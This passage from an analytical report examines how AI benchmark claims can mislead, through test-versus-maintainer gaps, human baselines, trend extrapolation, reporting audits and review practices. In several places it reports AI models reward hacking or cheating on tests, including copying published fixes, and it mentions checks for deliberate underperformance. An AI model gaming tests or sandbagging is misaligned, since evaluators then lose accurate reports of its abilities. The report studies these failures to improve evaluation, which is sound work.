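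Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A raw rate of 34% becomes a corrected rate of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their corrected ones. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise, but the averages imply slightly more than 40%.

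The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, and the correction raises the estimated share that were good enough to 58%. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad changes, that estimate would fall to about 51%.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points, still well above zero. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

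Some rejections concerned style or project conventions. In others, the maintainers found that the code broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR had asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The study covers one harness and models that are now more than a year old, so its 24-point gap cannot be used to correct current scores. The study does show that, for those models, a score of 60% did not mean that a project could merge the model's fixes for 60% of its bugs.

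### Is A the better software engineer?

METR's results also suggest that two models with similar test scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than the Anthropic models'.

A difference of this kind could reverse the result in the announcement. If maintainers accepted half of Model A's 124 passing solutions, the project would gain 62 usable fixes. If they accepted 55% of Model B's 114, it would gain about 63. The developer published nothing about acceptance rates.

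Even a full review by maintainers would cover only bug fixes. Software engineers also work out what users need, design new systems, review other people's code and keep old systems running. Skill at fixing bugs may well correlate with skill at this other work, but the developer would have to show that. It could give both models a sample of each kind of work and ask engineers to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Without that evidence, the claim should name the work the developer tested, such as "fixing bugs in open-source projects, as judged by the projects' own tests".

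### What a fair human baseline needs

Claims that a model is "better than experts" are based on comparing its score with a human baseline, which is people's score on the same tasks. People's scores depend on their circumstances, just as a model's depends on its harness and budget. Costa recommends that evaluators define the participants and their expertise, match the tools and time, keep repeated measurements, and document whom they excluded.

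When a claim compares a model with a group of people, the test should use participants from that group. A test against general practitioners cannot show that a model beats cardiologists. Evaluators should also report how much participants' scores vary, because a model can beat the average expert and still lose to the best one.

The tools and time that human participants should get depend on the question. A comparison of unaided knowledge can take away everyone's references, but someone deciding whether to use the model at work needs to know how people do with their normal tools and time. Motivation matters too, since participants who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to persist with a hard case. METR paid its maintainers by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

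### Microsoft's diagnostic system and its two baselines

Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians under several conditions. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

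1. The system or physician received a summary of two or three sentences.
2. They asked questions and ordered tests. A second language model, with access to the full case file, gave the results and made up plausible ones for tests that the file did not mention.
3. They committed to one diagnosis.
4. A third language model compared it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counted as correct.

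The 21 physicians were generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best physician reached 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5%. Mikhail (2025) reported the result under the headline "Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times more accurately ...".

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. This was reasonable because the published cases and their answers are online, but it also took away tools that doctors normally use. The physicians had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

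The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the 85.5% covers all 304. This probably favoured the physicians slightly, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Sampling error cannot explain the result either, because even if each of the 56 cases counted as a single observation, the physicians' 95% interval would extend only about 10 points each way.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*, with a stronger baseline. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the hard cases, while physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Physicians without references solved 22% of the hard cases, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*).

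| Cases and physicians' conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no references (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 66 points |
| Hard cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Hard cases, textbooks and web search (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

MAI-DxO scored about the same in both studies, but its advantage fell from 3.8 times as many correct diagnoses as the physicians to 2.3 times when the physicians had references. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise alike, the references raised their score by 14 points and closed nearly a quarter of the gap. The "four times" claim therefore depended heavily on not letting the physicians use references.

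The remaining gap is large and is strong evidence that the system outperforms generalists on these simulated cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) stayed close to this evidence, describing the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ended with "Than Real Doctors", which extends the claim to specialists and every kind of patient.

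In most hospitals, specialists or teams would handle cases this hard, and Microsoft did not test the system against them. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team. That depends on whom the system would assist or replace. A general practitioner is a fair baseline for a remote clinic with only one, but in a university hospital the system would have to improve on what the specialists already achieve together.

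The 2025 cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they come from hospital admissions, which leave out people whom doctors sent home. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That study could test the system in ordinary hospital work.

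Readers may also give Microsoft's software too much credit. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 78.6% on the hard cases with a simple prompt. The standard version of MAI-DxO raised that to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain, though it cut testing costs by about 40%. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that stronger underlying models account for much of the improvement in the newer study too.

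### From scores to a rate of progress

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure behind claims about the speed of AI progress. It comes from a curve of success rates that falls as the tasks take people longer:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)**

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and k sets how steeply success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, however quickly the model works. If k is 1, the same model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to 3 hours.

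The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range, or three doublings. If time horizons doubled every four months, that range would cover a year of progress, so the estimate for one new model cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Grading decisions can affect an estimate as much, as the decision about how to count hacked runs did for GPT-5.4.

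**New benchmark versions** can change the apparent speed of progress. The slope of 1.206 in Costa's August 2026 audit means that time horizons doubling every six months on METR's old task set would double about every five months on the new one. Joining the two series could therefore make progress appear to speed up when only the test had changed.

The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new doubling time could be from 4.3 to 5.9 months. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. Analysts can avoid the problem by using only models with scores on the new version. The audit contains 26 such models.

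**Test ceilings** make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a model starts at 50% and its odds of solving a task multiply by about 2.7 every year. Its score rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3. Broken tasks make scores level off even sooner.

A model's estimated time horizon can be longer than any of METR's tasks. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on how the curve fitted to its results extends beyond them.

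The choice of scale can also change how two tests appear to compare. Costa compared six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Differences between systems were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points, but almost the same size on both tests when measured on a scale based on the odds of a correct answer. With only six systems and two quite different tests, the data cannot show which description is better.

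When results share tasks, a trend can rest on less independent evidence than the number of results suggests. METR supplied 52 of the 71 observations in Costa's audit. That count matches two figures for each of the 26 systems METR measured, one at 50% reliability and one at 80%, so the 52 observations probably come from just 26 fitted curves. Costa calculates that the 71 observations are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources.

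If METR's tasks happen to suit AI models unusually well, testing more models on the same tasks will not reveal it. However, Costa chose the 62 systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data, so the figure does not show how much the whole field depends on METR.

Few systems in the audit had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, because all 35 open-weight models lacked a time horizon and 19 of the 27 closed models lacked a compute estimate.

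### The case for trends

Using the same tasks for many models also has an advantage, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the estimated doubling time. If the tasks make every model's horizon look ten times too long, every point on the logarithmic scale shifts by the same amount. Models would then reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or about 20 months later if horizons double every six months. That delay is a serious error in a forecast of next year, but a smaller one in a forecast of the next decade. The doubling time would be wrong only if the factor of ten grew or shrank as models improved.

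AISI's results on hacking tasks suggest that small token budgets hide some progress. METR's maintainer study suggests that tests may instead overstate progress in usable code, because corrected acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. However, the standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval includes zero, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR kept only models that had been the best at their release.

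METR calls its own evidence on the rate of improvement shaky and advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. Costa accepts that a trend over release dates can be useful for forecasting even without compute figures. He asks forecasters to state the benchmark version, set-up and data sources, and to test their method by predicting later results from older ones.

The developer in the announcement could draw a trend from much less. If its previous model had solved 100 of the 200 tasks six months earlier, it could claim a gain of 12 points every six months and predict a score of 98% in another eighteen months. If it assumed instead that the odds of success grow by the same factor every six months, it would predict 88%. Two scores are not enough to tell which assumption is right, and sampling error puts the 12-point gain anywhere from about 2 to 22 points when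 the scores are treated as independent. Both predictions would also be too high if 30 of the tasks were impossible to pass fairly, because the highest honest score would then be 85%.

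## How often each error appears in public reports

A missing safeguard is a reason to doubt a claim, but it does not prove the claim wrong. Proving that takes a retest or a fresh analysis of the results. The invented announcement lacks a confidence interval and a contamination check, among other safeguards. It would lack the same ones if Model A had led by 40 points, but then the developer would have been right that A does better on tasks of this kind.

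Audits of public reports mostly count missing safeguards. The share of reports with an actual error also depends on how often errors occur with and without the safeguard:

**share with an error = m × a + (1 − m) × b**

Here m is the share of reports that lack the safeguard, a is the error rate in those reports, and b is the error rate in the others. An audit measures m, but how much those reports add to the overall error rate also depends on a. If 84% of papers lack a statistical test, those papers would add about 4 percentage points if a is 5%, or 42 points if a is 50%.

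Retests measure a, but only for claims that somebody chose to retest, and people tend to choose suspicious ones. OpenAI's 59% figure for SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, since it covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble solving.

### Statistical tests in benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% of them, about 71, gave an uncertainty estimate or ran a statistical test when comparing results. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers to leave 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445.

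The other 84% did not necessarily draw false conclusions. A 30-point gap between two models on 5,000 tasks needs no statistical test, while a 5-point gap on 100 tasks does. The 16% figure does not separate these cases.

The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, on a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means two reviewers give the same answer 76% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Agreement on the question about statistical tests may have been higher or lower than average. Reviewer errors at this rate could shift the 16% by several points, but it is unlikely that most of the papers used proper tests.

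Researchers justified their choice of tasks more often than their statistics. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers they reviewed, and a comparison with human performance in 32.4%. In 27%, the researchers had picked at least some tasks because the data was easy to get.

### Missing settings and conflicting scores

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled a much larger collection of about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The scores come from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. The researchers checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These are the temperature and maximum answer length for an ordinary benchmark, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for an agent benchmark.

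At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of entries, and no agent entry gave the plan or the limits. Developers' own entries gave the fewest settings. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators' entries gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries gave none.

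These percentages describe database entries, which may contain less than the original reports. A setting on page 90 of a system card can count as missing if nobody copied it into the database. Some models also don't let the tester choose a temperature, so there may be nothing to report. The 96.5% is therefore a good measure of how little a reader learns from the public record of a score, but it doesn't reliably show how many tests can't be repeated.

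For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. In most cases that party was apparently an outside leaderboard rather than the developer, since developers were the only source for just 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Of 181 groups in which several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) contained scores more than 5% apart. Across all pairings reported by more than one party, the share was 7.2%. A writer who quotes either figure without its denominator can make disagreement look routine or rare.

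The 5% threshold also does not account for noise. Suppose two organizations each ran Model A once on the 200 tasks under identical conditions. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, their scores would differ by more than five points about 9% of the time. On a 30-problem mathematics contest with a standard deviation of 6 points, that would happen 56% of the time. Some of the 94 conflicts may therefore be due to chance. Others probably reflect different set-ups, which may explain the 7.1-point gap between the two OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 5.

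### System cards and outside evaluations

Angulo and colleagues read 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. A system card can describe fifty tests, so the coders judged each document by the first capability score in its main text to treat them all alike.

A document got full marks for elicitation if it identified a harness that readers could look up and gave at least two further details, such as the budget and the number of attempts. Five of the 38 documents (13%) did so, of which four were benchmark papers and one was an outside report. None of the 12 system cards got full marks, though all of them mentioned something about elicitation. The coding manual gives the example of a card that mentions a "single attempt" and a "standard internal evaluation stack", from which readers can learn the number of attempts but not which software was used.

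Contamination got less attention. Two documents (5%), both benchmark papers, described in detail how they checked for or prevented leaks of the tasks into training data. Six more mentioned the issue, but no system card did so for its first score.

These rates are rough because the sample is small. The 95% interval is about 6% to 27% for the 13% rate and about 1% to 17% for the 5% rate. Even zero out of 12 system cards is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The cards also come from only four organizations, whose reports tend to follow a house template.

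The rule of using the first score may also make system cards look worse than they are. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, gives token limits for the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, but such details don't count if a card opens with a different benchmark. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would describe elicitation more often than benchmark papers do, but the cards described it less often, by 21 points, with an interval from 5 to 42. They attribute this to the format, because a card that covers dozens of tests has little room to describe the method of each.

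A bigger weakness is that the two coders often disagreed about the same document. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

The coders worked independently and had not helped to design the study. Across the eight items they coded, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One of them coded five documents a second time and agreed with their own earlier judgments (kappa 0.84) much more than with the other coder's.

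A low kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. If two coders each marked 90% of documents "absent" at random, they would agree 82% of the time, and kappa would be zero. This explains the low values for the rarest items but not for elicitation, where the coders gave the same answer for only 48% of documents. On 11 documents, one coder accepted the description of the harness and the other did not.

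An author of the study then settled the 98 disputed answers, and at least two of the rates depended heavily on those decisions. The share of documents that gave separate scores for different parts of the benchmark was 39%, but different decisions could have put it anywhere from 14% to 51%. Only one of the 21 documents to which the question applied got full marks for explaining how the evaluator kept the model from finding answers during the test. Different decisions could have put that share anywhere from zero to 45%.

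Reed and colleagues examined fewer reports in more detail, comparing the biology and chemistry tests in three system cards from spring 2025 with 23 criteria from STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. Seven criteria were not even partly met in any card, including the one for providing a sample question. Eight criteria were fully met for at least one test in one card. The best-documented test in OpenAI's card for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, while no test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card met more than 5 of 19.

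Two analysts scored most of the tests separately and settled differences in a group, but the study doesn't report how often they disagreed. The three cards were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' cards were probably worse.

One of the omissions changed how the results looked. Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed steady improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, which made the model look expert-level. Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

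Reports also omit information about the people who run the tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' resources or access to the model, and none did so fully. Three mentioned conflicts of interest or how the evaluators were selected, but they mostly described contracts with the people hired for human baselines.

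Limitations were much easier to find, appearing in 18 of the 20 reports, though ten of those covered them only briefly. No report explained when its results would be out of date, which matters for claims that a model cannot do something. Staufer and colleagues scored only what a report disclosed, so a report could get full marks by stating that it had no outside review and explaining why. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, so one document is a poor guide to a developer's usual reporting.

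It is hard to tell whether disclosure is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards had become more detailed, but Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' general openness rather than their test reports. The most recent of these samples, by Angulo and colleagues, dates from about August 2026, so none of them includes the system cards of autumn 2026.

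### Older models and broad conclusions in applied research

Doctors, lawyers and teachers are more likely to see AI test results in their own fields' journals than in system cards. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of academic papers for studies that test named language models on practical tasks, and found 18,574 published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers and extract the details, and two people coded a sample to check its output.

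The estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general depends on that check. DeepSeek flagged only about 42% of abstracts. Compared with the human coding, it missed about a quarter of the general claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If s is the true share, then:

**0.42 = 0.75s + 0.05(1 − s), so s = 0.37 / 0.70 = 53%**

Gringras and Salahshoor used a more detailed version of this correction. Their interval, 47.3% to 57.9%, does not account for disagreement between the human coders. The estimate would be 50.2% with one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's. The share seems to be growing. In the human-coded sample, it was 42.4% for papers from 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

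A general conclusion can be right. A study of a dozen current models with tools supports a statement about "AI" better than a study of one old chatbot does, but the audit counts both the same way.

The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the score of the best model on the market at the time of the study and subtracted the score of the best model tested. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

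The calculation needs the date of the test, which only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave. For the rest, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. A longer delay moves the test back to a time when the best available model was weaker, which shrinks the gap. The last column converts the gap into time, using the index's average rise of about 12.5 points a year:

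| Date of testing | Median gap | Equivalent in frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 points | 14 months |
| 180 days earlier | 10.45 points | 10 months |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 points | 4 months |
| Date given in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 points | 3 months |

The median study therefore tested a model 3 to 14 months behind the frontier, depending on the assumption. Researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use recent models, so the last row may not be typical. Vague model names add uncertainty too. The audit counted a bare mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, and a less strict rule lowers the main estimate from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

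The gap is growing by about 4 points a year. The audit did not find that outdated models explain pessimistic findings. Papers with negative conclusions tested models about as close to the frontier as papers with positive ones did (a difference of −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20). Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

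Most of the papers also left out settings that strongly affect a score. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to tools, while 71.9% described the prompting. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied.

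Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers that combine three problems: a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, a poorly described or basic set-up, and weak grounds for interpretation. All three appear in 8.9% of the relevant papers if weak grounds means both a general claim about AI and no human comparison, and in 36.8% if either one is enough.

### The best available rate for each error

| Error | Best available rate | Documents | How far to trust it |
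|---|---|---|---|
| Differences too small to measure | 84% give no uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 445 benchmark papers (Bean and colleagues) | Good for conference papers up to 2024. No rate for company reports |
| Unreported variation between runs | 85% do not address randomness in the answers | 159 papers in leading medical journals (Ko and colleagues) | One field, and papers no newer than mid-2024 |
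| Contamination | 79% mention no check for leaks into training data, and 95% give no detailed account | 38 mixed documents (Angulo and colleagues) | Small sample, weak agreement between coders |
| Broken tasks and faulty graders | No general rate | Audits of single benchmarks | Each rate applies only to its own benchmark |
| Weak elicitation | 87% do not fully describe the harness and budget | 38 mixed documents (Angulo and colleagues) | Measures description, not the quality of the elicitation |
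| Selective reporting | No rate | None | Auditors see only published results |
| Conclusions wider than the test | 52.5% of abstracts generalize to "AI" | 18,574 applied papers (Gringras and Salahshoor) | Roughly 50% to 59%, depending on the coder |

The medical figure comes from an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025), which Gringras and Salahshoor summarize. The audit covers only journals in the top tenth of their field, so ordinary journals may do worse. In these journals, 50.9% of papers gave the date of the test, compared with 18.4% in the broader collection.

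The last row comes closest to counting the error itself, because an auditor can compare an abstract's conclusion with the models the study tested. Sorting the table from 95% down to 52.5% would not show which error is most common, because the other percentages measure how often information was left out, and the rows cover different documents from different years.

Comparisons within one audit are safer than comparisons across audits. In the sample of 38 documents, 35 mentioned elicitation and 8 mentioned contamination (leaks into training data), so evaluators clearly omit contamination more often. The difference in *full* accounts, five documents against two, is too small to rank the two omissions. In benchmark papers, missing statistics (84%) are more common than missing evidence of validity (47%).

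Selective reporting is the hardest error to count because reports don't mention the results that were left out. To count it, an auditor would need a list of every test the developer had planned or run. The database in *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but that field is empty for every benchmark. The private variants on Chatbot Arena show that selection happens, but nobody can calculate a rate from those cases.

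The figures on faulty graders in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro help readers interpret scores on those tests. They do not extend to other benchmarks, because OpenAI audited these two after finding reasons to doubt them. METR's reward hacking figure of at least 16% is similarly limited. It covers apparently successful runs on METR's own longest tasks and does not measure how often developers elsewhere catch or correct such runs.

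### Different documents, different directions

The audits count omissions but do not record whether the resulting errors overstate or understate a model's abilities. When a company's launch announcement omits the harness description, the company may have carefully tuned the harness for its own model, which would overstate the model's lead. The same omission in the company's safety tests may hide weak elicitation, which would understate a dangerous ability. The 51.9% disagreement figure in *Evaluation Cards* does not show how common either case is, because it counts gaps in both directions.

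Missing statistics in a benchmark paper can favor any of the models. The top-ranked model is the most likely to have been lucky, so its score will tend to be a little too high. The order of closely matched models will also be unreliable. The omission matters much less to a reader who only wants to know whether the tasks are easy or hard for current models.

Applied studies tend to understate what current AI can do, even when their results are accurate for the model they tested. In papers from the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Hospital staff who read the newest paper on AI diagnosis may therefore be reading about a model that was almost two years old when the paper was published.

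## Which review practices catch which errors

A reader can check the arithmetic of a capability claim in minutes, while an outside team may need months inside a company to check its safety report. Quick checks catch fewer kinds of error, but they are often enough to settle a claim.

### Recalculation from published numbers

A reviewer can work out what the figures in a report imply and compare that with the report's wording. This check reveals differences too small to measure, misleading denominators and figures that contradict each other. It reveals little about results the developer left out, and the reviewer takes the published scores as correct.

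Recalculation caught several of the errors described in earlier sections. Chan reanalysed OpenAI's biology study of GPT-4 and argued that the combined effect was significant. Reed and colleagues compared Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with published expert scores, and the model looked expert-level. Neither check required access to the models.

Recalculation is less reliable when the published number measures something other than what the claim is about. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He got that result with every economic model he used, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

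A simple model shows how much depends on such assumptions:

**research output = codeᵃ × other workṹ⁻ᵃ**, where the second exponent is 1 − a

Here a is the weight of coding in research. If other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output when a is 0.5, and twice the output when a is one third. Output also doubles if a is 0.5 but half of the new code is padding. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

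### Reporting checklists

A reviewer using a checklist marks which details a report includes. This can reveal missing information about every kind of error, but it cannot show that an error occurred. Two reviewers may also fill in the same checklist differently, as Angulo and colleagues' coders did. The developer has to do the extra work of writing a fuller report, which outsiders usually check.

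There is little evidence that checklists make claims more accurate. Reed et al., Staufer et al. and Angulo et al. all counted disclosures, but none retested the claims to see whether fuller reports were more often correct.

Four documents set out what a good report or evaluation should contain:

| Document | Scope | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (2025) | Biology and chemistry tests in developers' model reports | The test's relevance to the threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, results, baselines, and what result would have changed the conclusion | Voluntary |
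| NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026 draft) | Automated benchmarks of language models and agents | Good practice in choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's guidance (May 2026) | Outside evaluations of frontier models | The claim, tasks, tested system, budget, elicitation and validity checks | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice (2025), safety and security chapter | The most capable general-purpose models | Rigorous tests with strong elicitation, outside evaluators in most cases, and a report to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary to sign, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act |

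NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST may have issued a final version since then, which is worth checking before citing the draft. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, while STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish.

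OpenAI's guidance is the most specific about matching the set-up to the claim. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably choose. To compare models, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or several chosen in advance. To show that safeguards work, evaluators should test them against the strongest credible attack.

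The guidance suggests Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, as one possible shared harness. A harness built by one of the companies being compared may work best with that company's models, so an evaluator who uses one should also try another harness.

The guidance lists attempts, tokens, time and cost among the details to report, but not the number of tasks or a confidence interval. The developer in the invented announcement could therefore supply everything on the list and still call a five-point lead on 200 tasks proof that A is better. STREAM does call for reporting the uncertainty of the scores.

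The EU code differs from the other three because its signatories answer to a regulator. They must send the AI Office a detailed report on each covered model, and they must bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The public may see only a summary. The code can therefore help officials catch an error that readers of the system card can't see.

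### Plans fixed before the results

The evaluator writes down the tasks, the number of runs, the set-up and the rule for the conclusion before seeing any scores, then posts the plan with a date. For the invented announcement, the plan could have been:

> We will run Models A and B once each on all 200 tasks, in the same harness, with compaction and the same token budget. We will repeat a run only if the server fails. We will say A does better on tasks of this kind only if the 95% interval for its paired lead excludes zero.

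Under this plan the developer could not have published the best of A's five runs. It also could not have announced a win, because the interval for A's lead includes zero.

A test plan takes almost no effort to write, but it does not reveal broken tasks, memorized answers or a harness that suits one model. The plan must be public, or the developer can drop a test with unwelcome results without anyone noticing. The developer can change the plan if something goes wrong, such as a faulty grader, as long as the report states what changed and gives the result under both versions.

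Evidence that setting plans in advance prevents false capability claims is only anecdotal. The closest examples come from Starace and from Angulo and colleagues, who each reported that one of their own predictions had failed.

### Task audits

The auditor reads each task's description, reference solution and tests, then looks at how models failed. This reveals tasks that no one can fairly pass and tests that accept incomplete work. It does not show whether a score was due to luck or whether the developer got the model's best performance.

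OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are the best-documented cases of review catching errors, and they took a lot of skilled labour. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, in addition to the work done by AI agents and researchers. For SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks.

An audit before release can miss flaws in a benchmark. Software engineers made about 5,100 reviews for OpenAI when it built SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit still found serious flaws. The later reviewers could start from the tasks that a strong model kept failing, while the first reviewers had no such model.

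OpenAI notes that models now make these flaws easier to find, because they can inspect tests, code and failed attempts at a scale people can't. Benchmark maintainers therefore have reason to repeat an audit as models improve. OpenAI also hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks for testing models, since descriptions and tests taken from real projects were never meant to be used on their own.

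### Transcript review

In transcript review, a reviewer reads what the model did during the test, usually after another model has flagged suspicious runs. Transcripts can reveal reward hacking, answers the model looked up, refusals, and attempts that ran out of budget. They rarely reveal that the model remembered an answer from training, because it can just write the correct code.

Transcript review has caught errors in many documented cases. It led METR to halve its estimate for GPT-5.4, and CAISI and Cursor used it to find models copying published fixes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI model reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, so it checked for both overestimates and underestimates of the model's capability.

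Reviewers seldom know how many cases they missed, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on medical questions and found that it caught 83.3% of confirmed leaks on one benchmark. If 16 of every 100 successes were hacks and a review caught 83.3% of them, about three hacks would still be counted as successes.

The evaluator usually pays for the review, but the developer controls access to the most useful records. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research see its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Readers of a system card can see the reasoning and transcripts only if the developer publishes them.

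### Independent reruns

In an independent rerun, an outsider repeats the test with the same model, ideally in more than one set-up. This reveals variation between runs, scores that were high by luck, and elicitation that was too weak. A rerun that uses the same tasks and grader also reproduces any flaws in them.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest of small mathematics models is the strongest evidence for this practice because it tested many published methods in the same set-up, not just one suspicious result. For frontier models, the evidence is individual cases, such as Cursor's closed rerun of Claude Opus 4.8 Max.

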